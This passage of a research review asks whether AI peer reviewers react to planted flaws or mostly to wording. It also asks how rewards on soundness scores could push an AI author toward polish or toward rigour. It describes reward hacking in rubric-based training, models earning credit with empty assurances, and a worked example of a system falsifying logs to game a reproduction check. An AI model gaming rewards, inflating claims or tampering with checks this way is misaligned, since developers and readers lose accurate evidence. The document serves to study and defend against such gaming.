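- It added an unsupported result to a conclusion. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy and now mentioned a gain of 7% as well.
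- It weakened a result but left the conclusion alone. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

This gave 391 flawed versions. For comparison, the researchers made 540 versions with harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling, changing active sentences to passive ones, adding small language errors or moving the tables. A good reviewer should react to the flaws and ignore the harmless edits.

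Twelve AI reviewers read the papers. The researchers compared each review with the same reviewer's review of the original by the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall rating. No reviewer reacted significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits on any of these measures.

They also divided the difference between the reactions to flaws and to harmless edits by the standard deviation of the reactions to harmless edits. This is close to the comparison a developer needs, because it compares the effect of the science with the variation from wording and layout. The best reviewer scored 0.13 and the worst 0.02. A simulated reviewer that mentioned every flaw and lowered its rating scored 1.70, so the method could detect a reviewer that responded to flaws.

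The nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the effect is zero. If the versions were independent, an experiment of this size would often miss an effect below about 0.15 standard deviations. The AI reviewers may have reacted slightly to the flaws, but the experiment would have detected an effect close to the simulated reviewer's.

Three researchers with experience in language processing checked a sample of the inserted flaws and judged that 90% damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed with each other about this. Each flawed version also had only one kind of problem, and a careful reviewer might reasonably lower the overall rating only a little for a single overstated sentence. A soundness score could fall more, but the study did not measure one.

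The harmless edits caused a lot of variation in the reviews. When Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of the original and harmlessly edited versions, the overlap in the points the reviews made ranged from 27% to 57%. They recommend testing AI reviewers on several harmless variants of each paper and reporting the average. A developer could likewise compute a reward by averaging the scores of several rewordings of each draft. This would remove much of the random variation, but not a consistent preference for confident claims.

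### Finding an error and lowering the score

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are probably better at finding errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Current models caught the first set so easily that the developers had to replace it with subtler errors. *FLAWS* (2025) reports a similar problem with errors that GPT-5 inserted in papers. A first filter removed errors that were too easy, leaving 1,722 of 9,105.

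Dycke and Gurevych suggest that finding errors like these often depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. A model can spot a mistake in a well-known formula because it has seen the formula many times, but it has to compare parts of a paper to notice that the conclusion goes beyond the results. In an earlier study of retracted papers, GPT-4o-mini found about 40% of the errors reported in the retractions, yet it hardly reacted to the broken links.

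Most of these benchmarks check whether a review mentions the error, but a reward also requires the error to lower the score. An AI reviewer might list a planted error among its minor comments and still give the paper a 3 for soundness. A system trained on that score would then lose nothing by leaving the error in. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), one of these benchmarks, plants errors in 74 papers from eight fields and checks whether the review comments identify them. Its developers examined 40 of the planted errors and judged that only 33 were definitely errors, so a reviewer that ignores some of them may be right.

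Other designs could measure science sensitivity more directly if researchers recorded the soundness score for each version. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses subtle, clear and blatant errors, and includes a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms. A useful soundness score should fall more for a blatant error than for a subtle one, and should not fall for the clean copy. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) plants contradictions between parts of a paper, some of which a reviewer can detect only by looking at the figures. An AI reviewer that reads only the text would miss those errors, however good its reasoning.

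The two kinds of study used different models and different papers, so a developer can't combine their results into one ratio and would have to measure both sensitivities with the same reviewer. The results still look unfavourable, because AI reviewers raised soundness scores for more assertive claims, and other AI reviewers barely reacted when claims went beyond the evidence.

### Clear writing and checking soundness

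Part of a paper's soundness score should depend on its writing. A reader can't verify a badly described experiment and may reasonably doubt it. If editing makes the design clear and shows that the doubt was mistaken, the score should rise. The psychology benchmark's developers, for example, created many of its subtler errors by deleting key clauses. A paper that doesn't say how it chose its participants is less sound as evidence, and an author who knows the answer can fix this by adding a sentence.

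Baumann and colleagues consider the objection that automatic rewriting improves papers. They agree that AI can make papers more readable, but reply that the rewrites added no experiments and catered to the AI reviewer's preferences. This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because changing only the text can make a paper easier to check.

A better test is whether clearer writing helps reviewers tell sound papers from flawed ones. Suppose a researcher plants a flaw in a copy of a sound paper, then rewrites both versions in the same way. The scores below are invented.

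| Soundness score | Before rewriting | After a rewrite that aids checking | After a rewrite that only persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound version | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Flawed version | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Rewriting a sound paper to make it easier to check raises its soundness score, and so does making it more persuasive, so an experiment on sound papers alone can't distinguish the two effects. If the experiment also scores a flawed version of each paper, making both versions easier to check exposes the flaw and widens the gap between their scores, while making both more persuasive raises the two scores and leaves the gap unchanged. A developer could reward writing that makes papers easier to check without weakening the incentive to do rigorous work.

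Li and colleagues did not plant flaws, but their papers varied in quality, which allows a partial test. If the rewrites helped reviewers judge the research, the papers that human reviewers had rated highest should have gained the most. The combined rewrites raised the AI reviewers' overall ratings by 0.28 for papers that humans had rated 1 to 3, 0.23 for those rated 4 to 5, and 0.10 for those rated 6 to 7. Too few papers had ratings above 7 to be informative. Rewriting therefore slightly narrowed the gap between weak and strong papers. This is only modest evidence against the objection, because human ratings also reflect novelty and importance, and weak papers have more room to rise.

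The effect of confident claims is harder to defend as a response to clarity, because an experiment is just as easy to check when its authors describe the result cautiously. A reviewer could still treat confidence as informative. Authors usually know the weaknesses of their own work, and those with shaky results tend to hedge, so a reader who can't check everything may reasonably take cautious wording as a warning. That inference depends on the wording reflecting what the authors know, so it fails for a system that earns more reward by sounding confident.

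## Where optimization goes when soundness is rewarded separately

If a soundness score depends on wording as well as evidence, a system can raise it by doing better research or by describing the same research more persuasively. Managers who see only a few measurements of an employee's work face a similar problem. Two theoretical results about this problem help predict which kind of effort a reward will encourage, and recent training experiments give some evidence of what happens in practice.

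### Paying for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking, and the teacher has limited time to teach both.

Let t₁ be the teacher's effort on basic skills and t₂ the effort on thinking skills. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more of each. If the test has no random error, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

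α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

C is the teacher's personal cost of effort. C₁₂ is how fast the marginal cost of each kind of effort rises as the other increases, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of t₂ rises with t₂. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of t₂ the teacher drops for each extra unit of t₁. The best bonus is therefore the value of better basic skills minus the value of the thinking skills they displace. Suppose, for example, that an hour on basic skills is worth 1 and an hour on thinking skills is worth 2. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces 0.4 hours on thinking skills, the best bonus is 0.2. If it displaces 0.6 hours, the best bonus is −0.2, so the employer should not reward test scores at all, even though basic skills are valuable.

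In another of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor works carefully. If time spent on one replaces time spent on the other, and the job is worthless without careful work, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time. This result requires that the contractor do some careful work without a bonus.

A language model has a limited number of steps and words for each paper, even though it doesn't tire. Reinforcement learning also strengthens successful behaviour that the model already produces, and the model probably produces smoother introductions more often than well-chosen control experiments. A model may also have useful habits that no score rewards, such as reporting failed runs, and heavy training on review scores could remove them. The closest equivalent of a fixed fee is to train on the scores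 only a little or not at all.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for tasks that compete with it. A developer who can't measure rigour well may therefore do better by rewarding presentation less. They also show that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other. Similarly, a developer could train one model to run experiments and have another model, which receives no further training, write them up.

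*TIGER* (2026) describes a partial version of this for research ideas. A model that stays fixed during training rewrites each idea, and a reward model then scores how well the idea suits a particular researcher's taste. A separate judge subtracts penalties for weak novelty, feasibility or coherence. With this setup, the idea generator should gain less from its own phrasing, although the rewriter can still pass on an exaggerated claim.

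### Which rewards can induce rigour work

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when any reasonable reward can induce a particular kind of effort. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only features, such as test scores, and the value of feature i is

Fᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢ xⱼ)

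where xⱼ is the effort on action j, αⱼᵢ is how strongly that action affects the feature, and fᵢ always increases but may have diminishing returns. The reward can be any monotone function of the features.

Whether a reward can induce the desired action depends on how little effort the agent needs to replace it. Let κ be the smallest total effort, spread over any actions, that would raise every feature at least as much as one unit of the desired action. κ is never more than 1, because one unit of the action itself does this. If κ is below 1, the agent can match every feature with effort left over, so no monotone reward will induce the desired action. If κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the features will induce it. So if no weighted sum can induce an action, no more complicated monotone rule can either.

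Their classroom example shows how a second measurement can help. Suppose an hour of studying raises a student's test and homework scores by 2 each, an hour spent cheating on the test raises the test score by 3, and an hour copying homework raises the homework score by 3. If only the test counts, the student gains more by cheating. But matching the effect of an hour of studying on both scores takes two thirds of an hour of cheating and two thirds of an hour of copying, or 1⅓ hours. The teacher can therefore induce the student to study by giving suitable weight to both scores, even though studying is not the fastest way to raise either one.

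The example in the table applies this to review scores, and all its numbers are invented. The reproduction check stands for any test that rewording the paper cannot affect, such as rerunning its code.

| Effort | Soundness | Contribution | Presentation | Reproduction check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of polish | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0 |
| One unit of rigour work | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Rigour work per unit of cost, if it costs twice as much | +0.15 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.15 |

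Suppose first that the reward uses only the three review scores and that polish and rigour work take equal effort. With weights of 0.3 for soundness, 0.5 for contribution and 0.2 for presentation, a unit of polish earns 0.24 and a unit of rigour work earns 0.14. Rewarding soundness alone reverses the order, with 0.3 for rigour work and 0.2 for polish. Rigour work earns more whenever the weight on soundness is greater than the weight on contribution plus four times the weight on presentation. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 just satisfy this condition. In this case, separating the criteria lets the developer favour rigour work as intended.

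If rigour work takes twice as much effort as polish, 0.75 units of effort spent on polish raise every review score at least as much as one unit spent on rigour work. κ is therefore 0.75, and no non-negative weighting of the scores favours rigour work. Once rigour work takes more than 1.5 times as much effort as polish, even putting all the weight on soundness only rewards the system for polishing the parts of the paper that affect its soundness score.

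Adding the reproduction check changes the result because polish cannot raise the check's score. If the reward is the sum of the soundness score and the check, rigour work earns 0.30 per unit of cost and polish earns 0.20. Rigour work earns more than polish whenever the weight on the check is more than a third of the weight on soundness. If the developer keeps the original weights on all three review scores, rigour work still earns more as long as the weight on the check is above about 1.13.

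This solution can fail if the system can tamper with the check. Suppose falsifying a log raises the check by 1 per unit of effort. The system could then match a unit of rigour work with 0.75 units of polish and 0.15 units of tampering, so κ falls to 0.9 and polish plus tampering beats honest work under any weights. In this example, the developer has to make tampering hard enough that it raises the check by no more than 0.6 per unit of effort.

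Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the agent responds optimally and that one kind of effort can always replace another at the same rate. Polish probably doesn't work this way. In the rewriting experiments by Li and colleagues, a second pass raised ratings and a third added little. If polish can add only 0.2 or 0.3 to a soundness score, a system will polish first but will then have to improve the research to raise the score further. In that case the theory would be too pessimistic, and polish would mainly inflate soundness scores once.

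### Scores that rise while quality falls

Training experiments show why the inflation might not stop there. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a test that Gao and colleagues introduced the same year. A large "gold" reward model stands in for true human preferences and supplies the training data for a smaller proxy reward model. When a language model is trained against the proxy, its proxy reward almost always increases, but its gold reward rises for a while and then falls. Larger proxy models and more training data reduce this effect, called overoptimization.

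*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and describes reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training. A reviewer's fixed preference for a certain topic would do little harm if every draft were on that topic. A preference for confident wording is more dangerous because the system can make its wording more confident at every step.

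No published experiment appears to have trained an AI author on review soundness scores as a separate reward. CycleResearcher was trained on overall ratings, and LDC used separate rewards for the novelty, feasibility and effectiveness of ideas. The closest evidence comes from rubric-based reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge checks each answer against a list of criteria and a formula combines the results into a reward.

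### Training on requirements for research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a language model to write research plans. Another model extracted a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each of thousands of published papers. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans. It counted a requirement as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan met seven general guidelines, including no overlooked flaws, a well-justified rationale and efficient use of money and effort. The reward was the share of requirements satisfied, with a penalty for exceeding 750 words.

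Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans from the model before and after training on 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal.

| Criterion | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Overall | 70.0% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The experts, who were not involved in the reward, found the plans sounder even though the plans became less clear. Soundness here meant a thorough investigation that checked for confounders and tested its hypotheses robustly. This is the most encouraging result for criterion-based rewards in research.

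Soundness would be harder to improve in finished papers, because a plan can promise three control experiments in three sentences, but a paper requires running them. In terms of the effort example, adding rigour to a plan takes about as little effort as adding polish. The fall in feasibility fits this explanation, because the model lost nothing by adding work that somebody else would have to do.

The experts also judged a model from early in training, at step 100. Goel and colleagues chose it because scores from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4, began to diverge from the training grader's at around step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous details, which may have fooled the training grader. The training grader's scores for cost-efficiency also rose, while the stronger grader's fell. The experts' results don't show whether soundness would have kept improving with further training.

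In a separate test on a smaller model, plans satisfied 29.7% of requirements when the grader used both the specific requirements and the general guidelines. The share fell to 20.9% without the specific requirements and to 19.8% without the guidelines. A single soundness score from 1 to 4 resembles a general guideline, so a reward that also checks what a particular study needs may work better.

### Criteria that improve at the expense of others

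Experiments on medical and scientific questions had worse results. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with a fairly accurate judge and then had three stronger models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. When the stronger models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's medical answers for 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, training changed the quality of the medical answers as follows:

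| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain, and 8.6% was on correctness or things it should avoid. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of the second kind fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the imbalance caused the decline.

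A soundness reward could have the same weakness. An AI reviewer can easily see that a paper has an ablation study, error bars and a limitations section, but has more trouble establishing that the experiments contain no errors. A system can also mention a safeguard without using it. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "Vacuous Credit" for a related failure, in which a judge gives a high score on a criterion for empty assurances when the required content is missing entirely. A paper could earn similar credit by stating "we carefully controlled for confounders" without describing any controls.

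A better judge helps only partly. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker judge, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The better judge also roughly halved the loss of overall quality on medical questions.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence and showed which criteria the answers did worse on. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. To counter this, they removed a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no criterion always earned a reward. They then used the stronger judge to compare the step-600 answers to science questions by type of criterion.

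| Type of criterion | Criteria met with the full rubric | Criteria met when about half were dropped at random |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| Limitations | 52.4% | 64.8% |
| Impact | 48.9% | 58.0% |
| Examples | 59.5% | 63.4% |

Randomly dropping criteria helped the analytical ones most. Yang and colleagues conclude that reward hacking first hurts performance on criteria that take a lot of effort to meet. Rigour probably takes a lot of effort too. But dropout only slowed the decline. The largest model's score on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped.

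A developer with three review scores can't copy this method directly, because dropping soundness in some steps would leave the system rewarded only for presentation and contribution in those steps. It would make more sense to divide soundness into many specific checks and drop some of those.

Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, a method that gives extra weight to the criteria on which answers differ most. It did worse than the unmodified rubric, averaging 27.0% against 28.2% late in training. They suggest that POW3R put more pressure on criteria the model was already learning to exploit. This is a reason for caution about weighting soundness much more heavily, but the difference was small, and POW3R doesn't choose its weights by importance.

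### What gates and minimum rules change

A weighted sum lets a system make up for weak evidence with good writing, which appears to cause part of the harm in rubric training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a model on a weighted sum of medical criteria raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer made the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

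The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and recalculating the reward. Naming a medically relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. Every criterion earned points at a fixed rate however hard it was to meet, so the model had no incentive to attempt the difficult ones.

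They then put related criteria into groups and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. Under this rule, the expected reward for meeting one criterion depends on the chance of meeting the others. If a group has three criteria and the model meets each of the other two 90% of the time, meeting the third earns 81% of the group's weight on average. If it meets them only 20% of the time, the third earns 4%. Each group also had a failure clause that cancelled its credit if, for example, the answer delayed urgent care. The model trained this way scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the rubric. Grouping recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost under the weighted sum, but the model still scored well below where it started.

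This supports gates for a reward on papers, but the judge still has to recognize when a paper meets a requirement. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 36% of wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake if a single gate question covers whether a paper has adequate controls, baselines and statistics.

The effort example shows how much a gate can achieve when polish also affects the soundness score. Suppose a paper starts with scores of 2.4 for soundness and 2.5 for both presentation and contribution, and the system has 2.5 units of effort. Polish and rigour work require the same effort. The table shows the choice that earns the highest reward under each rule.

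| Reward | Rigour work | Polish | Final soundness score | Soundness gain due to polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three scores | 0 | 2.5 | 2.90 | 0.50 of 0.50 |
| Minimum score | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.95 | 0.40 of 0.55 |
| Sum, with a gate at 3 for soundness | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.00 | 0.30 of 0.60 |
| Soundness alone | 2.5 | 0 | 3.15 | 0 of 0.75 |

The gate and the minimum both make the system put some effort into rigour, which the plain sum does not. But half of the soundness gain under the gate comes from polish, and the system stops improving the research once it reaches the threshold. With 3 units of effort, it could pass the gate on polish alone and would put no effort into rigour.

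If rigour work takes twice as much effort, polish is the best choice under the sum, the minimum and the reward on soundness alone. The gate gives no reward for anything the system does, because even 2.5 units of polish raise the soundness score only to 2.9. Lowering the threshold to 2.9 would let the polished paper pass. By the logic of Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, no monotone rule can give rigour work a higher reward if polish raises every score at least as much for the same effort.

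A gate also makes small errors in the soundness score matter much more. Near the threshold, an extra 0.1 points can change the reward from 0 to 9, whereas under a sum it adds 0.1. A system that searches many drafts will therefore find some that pass only because their soundness scores are slightly too high. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a somewhat more forgiving gate, which sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. This gate tolerates one borderline result, but it doesn't help if the same persuasive wording raises several essential scores at once.

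Constrained training has the same weakness, because a system could reach the required average soundness score partly through polish. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies this kind of training for language models.

### When separate rewards reduce polish

A separate soundness reward reduces optimization for polish when research improvements raise the score more cheaply than rewriting does, and when the weights on other criteria are too small to cancel that advantage. Rewriting probably raises the score more cheaply at first. Baumann and colleagues paid about $0.25 for a rewrite. If a rewrite added 0.05 to the soundness score and a $20 experiment added 0.5 (both gains are invented), a dollar spent on rewriting would raise the score eight times as much. But if two rewrites used up the gain available from rewriting,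 they would add only 0.1, and any further improvement would require research.

Whether polish eventually stops raising the reward therefore matters more than how easily it does so at first. The gains from one-off rewriting by a prompted model seem to level off quickly. But a system in training has thousands of steps to find new weaknesses in the reward model, and in the rubric experiments the training judge's scores kept rising long after quality had peaked. A developer can test for this by having a stronger judge or human reviewers assess papers during training.

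If the wording that raises soundness scores differs from the wording that raises presentation scores, rewarding soundness separately only shifts which wording gets optimized. In the AI reviewers' scores, emphasis on the evidence affected soundness far more than presentation, and elaborate vocabulary affected neither. A soundness reward would therefore push a system less toward improving its prose in general and more toward making its evidence sound strong. This could be worse for readers than ordinary polish. Li and colleagues warn that optimizing papers for AI reviewers could reward assertive rhetoric over better evidence.

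Selecting the draft with the best soundness score can have the same effect, because drafts of one paper report the same experiments and differ only in how they describe them. To select for rigour, the developer needs candidates that differ in their research but are written as uniformly as possible.

A criterion's stated weight may also differ from its actual influence on training. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria can contribute unequal gains because a judge's scores for good and bad answers differ more on some criteria than on others. Suppose a system's drafts range from 2 to 4 on presentation but only from 2.8 to 3.2 on soundness. With equal weights, presentation can change the reward by five times as much as soundness can. A developer should therefore check how much each score varies among the system's own drafts before setting the weights.

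Several measures can limit the remaining pressure on the soundness score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method by Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) that finds the point at which a proxy reward stops tracking a better measure of quality, then trains a model only to that point. For soundness, this amounts to capping the reward at the level where the score stops being reliable. A developer can also collect new reviews of the system's papers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that repeating this process reduced overoptimization, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. *Debate as Reward* (2026) refines the judge's instructions and has several AI agents deliberate over each research idea. Deliberation could catch an unsupported claim,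 but if all the agents find confident writing convincing, they may agree on the inflated score.

The most dependable protection is a measurement that rewriting can't change, such as comparing the paper with its logs or rerunning its code. *PaperCritic* (2026) describes a reward for training AI reviewers that counts a criticism only if it is substantive and the paper or established knowledge supports its factual premises. As a further protection, a developer could deduct points from a paper for each criticism that passes such a test. A system could answer some criticisms by rewriting, for example by narrowing an exaggerated claim, and that would be a real improvement. If the criticism is that a control is missing, the system would have to run the experiment or limit the claim to what the existing evidence supports.
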